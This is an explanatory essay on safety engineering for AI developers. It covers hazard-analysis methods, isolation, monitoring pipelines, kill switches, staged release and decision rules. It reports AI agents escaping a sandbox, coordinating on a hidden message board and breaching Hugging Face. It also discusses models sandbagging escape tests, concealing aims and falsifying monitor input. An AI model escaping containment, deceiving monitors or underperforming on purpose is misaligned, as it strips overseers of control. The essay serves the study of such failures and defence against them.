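A needless stop is on the list because it can cause harm too. If the agent has deleted an old file but not yet written its replacement, stopping it leaves the software broken. False alarms can also make people less willing to give or obey the next order to stop.

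The last step is to explain how each unsafe order could come about. Carlucci and colleagues give four explanations for the late one:

- The team sees the problem, but its approval procedure takes too long.
- A warning exists but waits in a queue or gets lost on the way to the team.
- The warning arrives among so much routine data that the team overlooks it.
- Automated systems have already picked up the harmful output when the order arrives.

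Only a lost warning would normally count as a broken part. A language model wrote about 250 detailed scenarios covering all the orders in the study, and a second copy of the model grouped them into 35 general types.

### A requirement that names no cause

Carlucci and colleagues derive a requirement from the hazard about speed that the company must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action before the agent completes it. If the agent is too fast for that, the company must slow it down or hold back its output until oversight catches up.

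According to the public documents behind the study, human review starts about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. If an agent works for six hours and makes a dangerous change in the first hour, review starts at least five and a half hours after the change. An order to stop will then come too late unless another safeguard blocks the change. To meet the requirement, the company would have to check the agent while it works or hold its changes until somebody has reviewed them.

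The requirement is the same whether the agent has a hidden aim, has followed a malicious instruction on a web page or has mistaken the live database for a test copy. People can write it without knowing which of these will happen, but they have to know which actions matter for safety and how quickly each could do harm. They also have to accept slower work.

Two of the errors in the table occurred in the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI gave no order to stop after the alert in June, and its order in July came eight days after the agents first stole data. These errors are much easier to classify afterwards, but a limit on the time to intervene would have applied no matter which flaw the agents had used to get out.

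STPA would have helped less with emergent misalignment, because a diagram of orders and feedback gives an analyst no reason to expect that training on insecure code makes a model hostile. But an analyst could have started from the rule that safeguards must match the model in use and concluded that the firm should retest its agent after any fine-tuning. Those tests would have caught the problem only if they included questions about topics other than code.

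### How reasonable adjustments weaken several controls at once

STPA is mainly for finding flaws in the design of a system's controls. Carlucci and colleagues also used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, to look for problems that arise from ordinary work.

The analyst describes the work as a set of functions, such as writing code or monitoring the agent. For each function, the analyst notes what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, what regulates it and what time limits apply. Two functions are coupled if the output of one affects the other. The analyst then asks what would happen if several functions varied at once, each within its acceptable range.

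One of the six functions in the study's model, setting policies and permissions, regulates four others: the developer's work, the agent's work, code review and monitoring. Over several months, people add exceptions to the permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything and leave the review requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but people make all of them under the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and fatigue from false alarms, so the safeguards weaken together.

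In a hypothetical case, a reviewer has 20 hours a week to check 60 changes, or 20 minutes for each. The firm then uses the agent more, and the number of changes rises to 240, leaving five minutes for each, although the written policy still requires a person to review every change.

Carlucci and colleagues describe three other patterns. When the company upgrades its model, the monitoring is still tuned to the old one, so gaps in monitoring can suddenly appear. As the agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate, they become the standard for judging its later work, and any systematic error ends up in the tests that should catch it. Finally, reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code, and tend to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. A company could test for this last pattern with fairly little effort by showing some reviewers the code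 without the explanation.

The researchers had no internal records, so they could not check whether any of this is happening. They recommend that regulators consider requiring companies to report measures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, how much code agents write compared with how much reviewers can handle, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions. Companies would publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, because details of monitoring gaps could help an attacker.

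### Powers with no named holder

System-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), which comes from a 2015 MIT thesis by Cody Fleming, is for systems that exist mainly as a plan. Analysts read a document describing how people intend to run the system and look for orders that nobody is assigned to give, missing feedback, and controllers that might work against each other.

AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and legislation. They found about 50 points where the controls were incomplete or inconsistent. The sources described monitoring, access controls and code review in some detail but were much vaguer about who was in charge. They named nobody to carry out four tasks:

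- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model can reach
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of models, and summarising it every quarter
- reporting incidents to the regulator

California's SB 53 requires the last two, so outsiders could reasonably expect to check them. The sources also described four tools that enforce rules, including sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but did not identify who writes the rules. If nobody has that job, nobody is well placed to notice the slow drift that the researchers used FRAM to describe.

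Carlucci and colleagues also note that an executive responsible for safety can authorise temporary use of a model inside the company before a full audit, but they found nobody with a matching power to cut back its use. Their table complicates this claim, because it gives the same executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. A narrower gap clearly remains over who can pause a model that is already in use.

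The researchers acknowledge that someone inside a company may hold a power even if no holder is named publicly. Because the company they analyze is a composite, the study also can't show which developers have which gaps. At least one missing link is on record at OpenAI, where news of the agents' message board had not reached the leaders responsible for incidents by early July.

### Two earlier studies of AI

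*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an agent that does research inside an AI company and might send secret code to outsiders. It also considers a late shutdown order, but with a different cause. The security team detects an attempted theft but lets the agent continue because the agent is in the middle of urgent research. The team believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. To solve this problem, the team would need the power to stop the agent without the managers' consent. A faster alarm would not help, because the team already knows about the attempt.

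Mylius based his analysis on a published sketch of a safety case and found causes that the sketch had not spelled out. The sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so finding more causes is weak evidence that STPA is better than other systematic methods, and Mylius doesn't claim that it is the only way to find them. His stronger argument is that STPA links each cause to an unsafe order, a hazard and a loss. A company could use these links to build a safety case and to see which claims to revise when the system changes.

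He expects companies to object that the method costs too much, and cites a pilot at Google in reply. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known earlier about the defects they found. This estimate is encouraging, but it comes from a Google report co-written by John Thomas, who also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

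Barrett and colleagues define loss of control more broadly, as any case where a system moves outside its safety constraints. They sort the possible causes by where they arise in the control loop.

| Part of the loop | Examples of causes |
|---|---|
| How the controller decides | Safety limits are missing; managers relax them after a period without accidents; the company depends on the AI too much to switch it off; people react too slowly |
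| What the controller believes | The company overestimates or underestimates what the AI can do |
| The AI system | It pursues only some of its intended goals, or gives them the wrong priority |
| Orders and feedback | They arrive late, incomplete or wrong |

Leveson observes that controls often get worse for years before an accident. She thinks investigators should ask why they weakened, as well as what set off the accident. Barrett and colleagues take up her observation and recommend regular audits and a formal check whenever the system changes.

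Their analysis covers a single loop in which people control a system containing AI during normal operation. It leaves out interactions between AI agents, so it would not have covered the message board that OpenAI's agents used. The researchers tried their list of causes on only one case, an invented intelligence agency whose AI looks for bomb threats in chats, and they did not compare the list with those from other methods. The AI studies also aren't fully independent of each other, because Fillingham worked on two of them and both of those teams thank Mylius for his advice.

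### Comparisons with older methods

Engineers have compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested all three at the University of Stuttgart. They divided 21 students into three groups and asked them to derive safety requirements for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system.

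| Method | Share of all the requirements found | Share of the types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA scored higher on both measures but took longer. It produced 36% more requirements than FMEA, but about 10% more per minute of work. The first column adds up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement once for each method that led to it. A group could therefore raise its score by splitting one requirement into several. The researchers also took some of the types in the second column from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured her method.

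The experiment had only three groups, so each method had only three trials, and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. A student who was developing software for STPA also took part in the pilot study. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners using STPA think of a wider range of problems than beginners using fault trees. It is weaker evidence about experts, or about whether the additional requirements would prevent accidents.

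*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found that the two methods gave similar results. The researchers applied FMEA to a system that brakes a car automatically to avoid a collision, then compared the results with an STPA from an earlier study by the same lead researcher. They used a version of FMEA adapted to software, so part of STPA's advantage in other studies may come from comparing it with methods designed for hardware.

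Leveson and colleagues ran their own comparison of STPA with ARP 4761, a set of recommended practices for assessing aircraft safety that includes fault trees and FMEA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that STPA identified hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the standard process had missed, especially hazards involving software and people. But Leveson's team had reanalysed the standard's worked example. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), a discussion among safety engineers, one participant accepted this as a normal way to compare methods but was wary of generalising from it. An example written to teach a procedure may well be less thorough than the analysis of a real aircraft.

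*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA, this time over functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when a system's functions go wrong. The comparisons support using STPA alongside older methods, particularly where software and people interact, but they don't give a reliable figure for how many more hazards STPA would reveal at an AI company.

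### Choosing what to fix

The results of an STPA depend on the analyst's judgement about where the system ends, who counts as a controller and which losses matter. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards in the same sources. For example, their table doesn't connect the late order to stop with the hazard of an agent that works too fast for its overseers, although another team might well have. The method records each step, so a reader can at least see the missing link and argue about it.

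The analysis also doesn't show which problems are most likely. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for systems trained by reinforcement learning, describes STPA as a worst-case method. A manager who can fix only five of the 35 types of scenario needs another way to choose them. Carlucci and colleagues left their findings unranked because they thought that estimates from public documents would look more precise than they were. Mylius suggests starting with the losses that matter most, but this gives a delay that happens weekly the same priority as one that might happen once in a century.

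A company could estimate some of the missing numbers itself. If the safety team practised stopping an agent 50 times and was too late in five, the company could use a rough failure rate of 10% in an event tree. Drills like this could show how often a slow approval procedure causes a failure, but it would be much harder to estimate how often managers would overrule the security team in a real emergency, since everyone in a drill knows that no important research is at stake.

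None of the AI studies had access to a company's actual controls. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) points out that analysts normally carry out an STPA with the people who design, manage and operate the system. The firm's network engineer, for example, knew about the forgotten supplier login, but no public document would have mentioned it. FRAM depends even more on inside knowledge, because analysts use it to study how people really work, which often differs from the written procedure.

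FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is trying to do their job under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately avoided its monitors would violate this assumption, and Carlucci and colleagues limit their four patterns to cases without such intent. Analysts can include a hostile agent in an STPA, and one of the 35 scenario types covers false or fabricated feedback. But a limit on the safety team's response time is useful only if the team receives a warning, and an agent that can falsify the monitor's input could prevent that warning.

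## Safeguards that do not depend on knowing the cause

Some safeguards work even without a warning. They limit what a system can reach, how fast it can cause harm and how hard the harm is to undo. If the firm with the coding agent holds every deletion for 24 hours, the delay protects the customer database no matter what prompted the command.

### Portable pumps and generators

American nuclear plants adopted a safeguard of this kind after the tsunami at Fukushima. In March 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered every plant to prepare to lose all its permanently installed AC power indefinitely. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned the order into a general rule. Whatever caused the loss, a plant must be able to maintain or restore cooling of the reactor core and the spent fuel, and protect the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material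 from escaping. The Southeast Compact Commission's *NRC to Issue Final Rule for Mitigating Severe Events at U.S. Reactors* (2019) adds that plants must assume they have lost their normal means of removing heat, as Fukushima did when the tsunami wrecked its pumps.

Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes three phases in which a plant relies first on installed equipment, then on portable equipment stored at the site, and finally on supplies from elsewhere, which must maintain cooling indefinitely. Each of the first two phases has to last only until the next is ready. If a plant's batteries last eight hours and a crew needs six to connect a generator, the crew has two hours to spare, which a blocked road could easily use up.

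The industry's first order was for 300 pieces of equipment, including pumps, air compressors and small generators. Regulators planned to oversee periodic tests, since a pump that has sat unused for years may not start in an emergency. Choosing where to store the off-site equipment was difficult. An industry official quoted in Nuclear Engineering International warned that a depot with good transport links might be exposed to tornadoes or earthquakes.

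Exchange Monitor reported that the commissioners were divided over the final rule. The majority required plants to protect the portable equipment only against natural hazards as severe as those in each plant's original design, and left newer estimates of floods and earthquakes to reviews of each plant. If nobody acted on a newer estimate, one flood could still disable both a plant and the portable pumps meant to work whatever the cause of an emergency.

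### Limited access and isolation

The closest counterpart in AI is a limit on what a model can access. Suppose the firm has 200,000 customers and lets the agent work on a copy of 1,000 of their records. If the agent can access only the copy, nothing it does can damage the originals.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now applies this idea. OpenAI says it trains frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes and virtual machines, with network barriers that cut off the whole group of computers. In August, it said it had designed its network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service could not by itself open a route to the internet. It also said it had removed shared services that might be vulnerable, which addresses the common cause behind the breach of Hugging Face.

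OpenAI continuously tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These models are realistic attackers because they are about as capable as the models the barriers must contain. But their failure to escape is good evidence only if they tried their best, and OpenAI has said it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly held back.

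Isolation is hardest to maintain when the agent has useful work to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through a service they needed to install software, and the firm's agent will eventually need real data or a connection to a supplier. The agent's work also leaves the sandbox, so if it writes a faulty program and the firm sells it, the fault reaches customers even if the agent itself never escapes.

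### Staged release

A developer can also limit harm by releasing a model to a few users first. For example, a developer that expects a million tasks a day at full release could start with 1% of that for two weeks.

| Failure rate per task | Expected failures in the trial | Chance of at least one in the trial | Expected failures in two weeks of full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | Almost 100% | 1,400 |
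| 1 in 1 million | 0.14 | 13% | 14 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0014 | 0.14% | 0.14 |

The trial would almost certainly reveal the most frequent failure at a hundredth of the harm. It would probably miss the other two, and the last could still be the worst if each occurrence did enough damage. A small trial can also miss failures that depend on the number of agents, such as agents passing plans to each other, and harms that take longer than two weeks to appear.

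OpenAI gave its own employees early access to a model built to work for long periods. After several incidents, it paused internal use, rebuilt the model's safeguards and wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. The company says doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. The incidents show that a limited release can expose problems that earlier tests missed. The new tests are less informative about failures that had not yet occurred.

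Staged release works only if developers can learn safely from the early stages. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a research test, before any release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns more generally in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The developer must also be able to withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone may already have a copy by the time the first problem appears.

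### Monitoring for unusual behaviour

Monitoring can catch a type of failure that nobody has identified, if the failure looks different from normal work. For example, a firm might flag any session where an AI agent opens ten times as many files as usual. This would catch many kinds of fault, but it would also flag a large, legitimate clean-up of files.

False alarms are a serious problem when dangers are rare. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of which are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If a slower second check dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones, staff receive about eight true alarms and ten false ones. They can investigate 18 cases properly, but the two checks together miss about a fifth of the dangerous sessions.

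OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence of this kind. Activation probes, which take little compute, check for worrying patterns inside the model. A second model reviews what they flag, and an investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases. Another automated investigation can follow before a person receives an alert.

OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes let through. Random sampling doesn't depend on anyone knowing what to look for. If the same misbehaviour gets past the probes 14 times, the sample has about an even chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.95¹⁴), though the reviewer must still recognise it. A one-off disaster that gets past the probes has only a 5% chance of being sampled. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI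 Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, activity from OpenAI's frontier training runs and from its staff's use of its coding agent, Codex, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the July attack through the new system. It says the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This suggests the system could catch a repeat of that attack, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying the attack, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the result. In July, OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on the tests where the attack began.

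Much of this monitoring relies on models revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, and OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends hiding that reasoning from the automated graders used in training, because training could otherwise reward models for reasoning that looks harmless. The article also describes a recommendation to keep agents' transcripts in unalterable storage, so that investigators have a reliable record if the live monitors miss something.

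### Stopping and rolling back

Monitoring limits harm only if somebody can act on it. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the system checks a job's identifier whenever the job requests output from a model. After an order to stop a job, Control Room refuses all further requests from it. OpenAI put the check in the shared software that runs its models rather than in the code for individual experiments, which researchers often change. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

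Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives OpenAI's timings for the 20 September incident, which happened before Control Room existed. These timings suggest where the remaining delay lies.

| Step | Time, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The monitor raised an alert in September | Within 15 minutes |
| A person began reviewing it | 3 minutes later |
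| Staff ended the run by hand, after the automatic stop failed | About 2.5 hours after the alert |
| Staff must pause a job unless they can show the alert is false (August rule) | 30 minutes after the alert |
| Control Room ends the model's output | At most 35 seconds after the order |

Suppose an agent is copying 100 customer records a minute. If an alert comes after 15 minutes, people decide to stop the agent 30 minutes later, and it stops within 35 seconds, it would copy about 4,600 records, fewer than 60 of them after the order to stop. If the whole process took as long as it did in September, the agent would copy 16,500. OpenAI is trying to cut the 35 seconds to zero, but faster decisions would prevent far more copying. In September, people were also confused about whether they should stop the run, and a faster switch would not have solved that.

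CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it uses the system or how many stops were false alarms. It also notes that a research program may keep running after it loses access to the model. A stop order therefore ends the model's decisions, but not necessarily the processes it has already started.

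Any such switch works only if the model runs on computers the developer controls, so it could not stop a stolen copy. In TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said that current safety software is built on the assumption that the hardware is secure and that people can pull the plug. He wanted stopping mechanisms in the hardware as well.

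Refusing every request when the switch fails is sensible in research, where the main harm is delay. It could be dangerous in a hospital that relies on a model to watch patients. Before using the same design, a hospital would need a safe way to keep watching them, such as having nurses take over.

Rolling back means returning a system to an earlier state. If the firm keeps daily copies of its database for 30 days, it can undo a bad change whether the cause was the agent, a thief or a broken disk. The copies are useless if the agent can delete them, or if it began corrupting records 45 days before anyone noticed. Backups also can't undo data theft, so the firm has to rely on limits that prevent such harm.

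### Layers of different design

These safeguards have different weaknesses, so a mix of them protects better than several of one kind. In its November account, OpenAI groups its protections into four layers: the model's alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. The balance between them changes as a model approaches release, and a safety review comes before each new stage.

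| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in closed environments | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | Alignment, controls on the surrounding system, live monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI | Alignment and controls on the surrounding system |

This order makes sense because OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment during training. It also means that isolation, the layer that depends least on understanding the model, is weakest once millions of people are using the model. OpenAI says employees can give a model access to the wider internet and the company's messages and code. The company then depends more on alignment, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation.

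In that work, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for also respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had expected the reverse. The finding is reassuring about those warnings, but it confirms that behaviour in a test can differ from behaviour in use.

The four layers also share some dependencies. Alignment and monitoring could both fail if a model learned to conceal its aims, and one administrator's account might control both the sandbox and the monitors. OpenAI's description doesn't include a measurement of how often the layers fail together. Some outside evidence may follow, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will assess parts of OpenAI's work, with METR examining alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Until they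 report, the performance figures are OpenAI's own, and it has a strong interest in how they look because California is suing it over alleged losses of control.

### Preparing for harms that get through

Other safeguards lie outside AI companies. Bernardi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that developers' restrictions become less effective as more people can build or obtain a given capability, so societies also need ways to avoid, withstand and repair the harm it can cause.

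In the ransomware example, criminals using the AI model caused $45 million of harm a year. If half of the victims could restore their files from tested backups and lost $500,000 each, the total would fall to about $26 million. The saving would be the same whichever model the criminals used, and the backups would also help after a fire. Hospitals that can work on paper and laboratories that can quickly identify a new disease are also useful in an emergency, whether or not AI contributed to it.

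AI developers can contribute to these defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* describes Aardvark, an OpenAI agent that finds software flaws and proposes fixes, and a planned programme to give qualifying users access to stronger tools. Such tools help only after somebody installs the fixes, which may take a large bank days and a small clinic months, if the clinic installs them at all.

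Preparation is also too slow for some harms, since building vaccine factories takes years, and no backup plan can restore a society after permanent loss of control over AI. For harms on that scale, protection has to come almost entirely from prevention.

### Requirements without a probability

Engineers can write some of these protections into a design as fixed requirements. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life". The firm's equivalent could be that no single failure may permanently destroy the customer database. To check this, the engineers assume that each part in turn fails in the worst way and ask whether the data would survive. They would find that the design doesn't meet the requirement, because the permission check and the backup depend on the same login service. They don't need to know how often the service breaks or why.

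The requirement ignores joint failures and can rank a less safe design above a safer one. Two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would meet it, although both would fail together once in 100 times. A single safeguard that fails once in 10,000 times would not meet it, although it is 100 times safer. Analysts also have to decide what counts as one failure. At Fukushima, for example, one tsunami disabled many generators, which could be counted as one failure or many.

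Probability estimates can correct for these problems, and fixed requirements can protect against errors in those estimates. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessments of other risks. After Fukushima, an NRC task force recommended that defence in depth remain the main principle of nuclear regulation, with probabilistic risk assessment in support. The comparison shows that combining the two approaches is practical, but not that it is enough, since banks had both minimum capital requirements and risk models before the 2008 financial crisis.

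OpenAI's August standard that no single compromise should give access to the internet is a requirement of this type. An outside assessor could check it one component at a time, which is easier than checking a claim that escapes are very unlikely.

### Proofs of safety

Touzet and colleagues think AI needs firmer guarantees than this, but such guarantees are hard to provide for today's models. Engineers design an aircraft from parts they understand, whereas developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody has a complete plan of how the result works. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research on AI systems that people can prove safe.

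*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes one version of the idea, which has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions will meet it. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

For the firm, the model of the world might contain the database, its backups and every command the agent may use. The safety statement could be that at least one complete copy always survives. If a program proves that no permitted sequence of commands can break this rule, the database is safe from those commands whatever the agent's goals. Testing a million sequences could not establish this, because an untested sequence might still break the rule.

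But the proof covers only what the model of the world contains. If nobody included the forgotten login to the supplier's network, the agent could disrupt the supplier without contradicting the proof. Nor would the proof cover a fire that destroyed every copy. Deciding what to include brings back the problem of the incomplete list. It is much worse for a safety statement such as "the model will not help to start an epidemic", which would require a mathematical account of biology and human behaviour.

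seL4, a small program at the core of some secure computer systems, shows the value and limits of a proof. In 2009 its developers proved that its code matched its specification, which ruled out whole classes of programming error. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let programs infer secret data from how processors behave. The proof still held, but it assumed that the hardware worked correctly and did not cover leaks through timing.

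Proofs are therefore most promising for small, well-defined parts of a system. A firm could try to prove that its permission check never approves a deletion unless a second copy exists, and rely on other methods for the agent itself. The guarantee would be narrow, but it would not depend on predicting the agent's behaviour.

### Complexity and complacency

Each added layer can introduce faults of its own, as Perrow warned. In December 2024 OpenAI installed a monitoring service that overloaded the servers controlling its computer systems, and ChatGPT and other products went down. Webtekno's *OpenAI Tarihindeki En Büyük Kesintinin Nedenini Açıkladı* reports that staff spotted the problem minutes before it reached customers but could not fix it quickly because the servers were overloaded.

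This is a good reason to use simple safeguards that don't depend on the systems they protect. OpenAI promised to introduce such changes in stages and to make sure that engineers could always reach the servers. Adding a safeguard also changes the system, so it needs the same caution. Control Room uses a few shared routes, which makes it simpler to check than separate switches in every experiment, but one error in Control Room could affect every research job.

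Extra layers can also make people less careful with the first one. Suppose the agent attempts a harmful action in 1% of tasks, and the firm adds a monitor that blocks 90% of these attempts. Harmful actions now get through in 0.1% of tasks. If the engineers then become less careful and the agent's rate of attempts rises to 5%, harmful actions get through in 0.5% of tasks. If it rises to 10%, they get through in 1%, the same as before the firm added the monitor.

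The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sees signs of this in the industry. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, he praises OpenAI for pausing its long-running model but says that people have become numb to misaligned models. He thinks that repeatedly patching the latest symptom and relying on monitors to catch the rest will fail as models improve. His worry is plausible, but it is a judgement, and he offers no measurement of complacency. A company could measure part of it by counting how often each layer stops something. If the monitor's true alarms rise from one a month to ten while the amount of work stays the same, the layers before it are getting worse, even if no harm has occurred.

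### The cost in speed and usefulness

General protection also slows down the many tasks that would have gone well. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered, though this varied widely between jobs. The company also reported that its new isolation rules brought great cost and delays to research. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Nuclear plants face less of a trade-off, because a portable pump kept in a shed doesn't interfere with generating electricity.

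Restrictions can also push activity elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's allocation of processors to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after stricter rules began, while other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Whether this shift reduced the risk depends on how dangerous the other work was and how well OpenAI protected it.

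A company that takes these precautions alone may lose ground to competitors. OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, and it argues for common standards so that developers who take more precautions are not at a disadvantage. The argument is reasonable, even though such standards would benefit OpenAI, which has already taken some of the precautions.

Limits on an AI agent are easier to justify when a company sets them according to how quickly an action could do harm and how hard it would be to reverse. The company can let its agent edit test code freely, since restoring an old version takes a minute. It can keep a 24-hour wait for deletions, because the wait delays few tasks and a mistaken deletion could be permanent.

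## Deciding when probabilities cannot be trusted

Even with good general safeguards, a developer has to decide whether to release a model, often when its own staff would not agree on the probability of harm. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, some of which don't require probabilities.

### Three rules applied to one decision

Suppose a new model may be sound or have a hidden defect. The developer can release it to everyone now, release it in stages or hold it back. The invented numbers below measure benefit and harm to everyone affected, on a single scale.

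| | The model is sound | The model has a hidden defect |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −100 |
| Staged release | +7 | −8 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

Under the expected-value rule, the developer weights each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest average. If p is the probability of a defect, releasing now is worth 10 − 110p, staged release is worth 7 − 15p, and holding is worth 0. Releasing now is best if p is below about 3%, staged release is best between about 3% and 47%, and holding is best above about 47%.

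The rule only needs a probability accurate enough to fall in the right range. Engineers who put the chance of a defect at 5% and 40% would both choose staged release. Near the 3% boundary, underestimating the chance does much more harm than overestimating it. A developer who believes the chance is 2% when it is really 10% will release now and do 6.5 points worse, on average, than with a staged release. One who believes it is 10% when it is really 2% loses only 1.1 points by being too cautious.

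Averages can also mislead when a loss is permanent. If a gambler stakes everything on ten bets in a row, each with a 90% chance of doubling her money, she ends up on average with 357 times what she started with, but she has a 65% chance of ending up with nothing.

The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If the developer would bear only a fifth of the harm and ignored the rest, it would release the model immediately even if the chance of a defect were as high as 14%.

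Under the worst-case rule, also called maximin, the developer compares only the worst outcome of each option. These are −100, −8 and 0, so the developer holds the model back. The rule needs no probabilities, but it would lead to the same choice if the chance of a defect were one in a billion, or if a successful staged release were worth 7,000 points. The choice can also change if the table leaves something out. If holding back a sound model would lose the developer 20 points, because customers would turn to a rival's less safe model, the worst outcome of holding would be −20 and the rule would favour staged release.

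Regret is the gap between what the developer gets and the best it could have got if it had known the truth about the model. Under the minimax regret rule, the developer picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | Regret if sound | Regret if defective | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Staged release | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Hold | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The rule narrowly favours staged release. If a defect in a staged release caused a loss of 11 points instead of 8, the rule would favour holding. It also doesn't account for probability, so it would favour a staged release even if the developer were almost certain of a defect.

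A stranger problem is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the developer could also rebuild the model, which would gain 5 points if the model had a defect and lose 15 if it didn't. The largest regret becomes 13 for staged release, 10 for holding and 25 for rebuilding. The developer would now hold the model, although it has learned nothing new about the model and doesn't intend to rebuild it.

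### Plans that work in many possible futures

Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy, postpones the argument about probabilities. Analysts simulate a plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan to deal with those conditions and run the simulations again. People who disagree about how likely a drought is can still agree on whether a plan would survive one. Someone must still judge which of the remaining failures are worth paying to prevent.

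In 2010 Robert Lempert and David Groves of RAND published an analysis for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. They found that the agency's plan could become very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. In their simulations, letting the agency adapt its plan over time removed 72% of the high-cost outcomes. One of the best versions removed more than 80%. In that version, the agency expanded groundwater storage and water recycling early, then invested in efficiency and storm-water capture if it projected a shortage.

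The projected shortage is a trigger, the main feature of an adaptive plan. The planners decide in advance what to measure, what value will trigger action and what the action will be. The trigger has to leave enough time to act. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the safeguards take eight months to build, work has to start when the ability is at a quarter of the dangerous level. If it doubles every two months, work has to start at a sixteenth of that level.

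No AI company appears to have published a robust decision analysis of a model release, but capability thresholds are a simple form of adaptive plan. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early policies and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. The companies could also update the policies as they learned more. An adaptive plan has to allow such updates, but they also let a company change a threshold just before its model reaches it.

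In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that every AI company should have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to pass one of a shared set of capability levels. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

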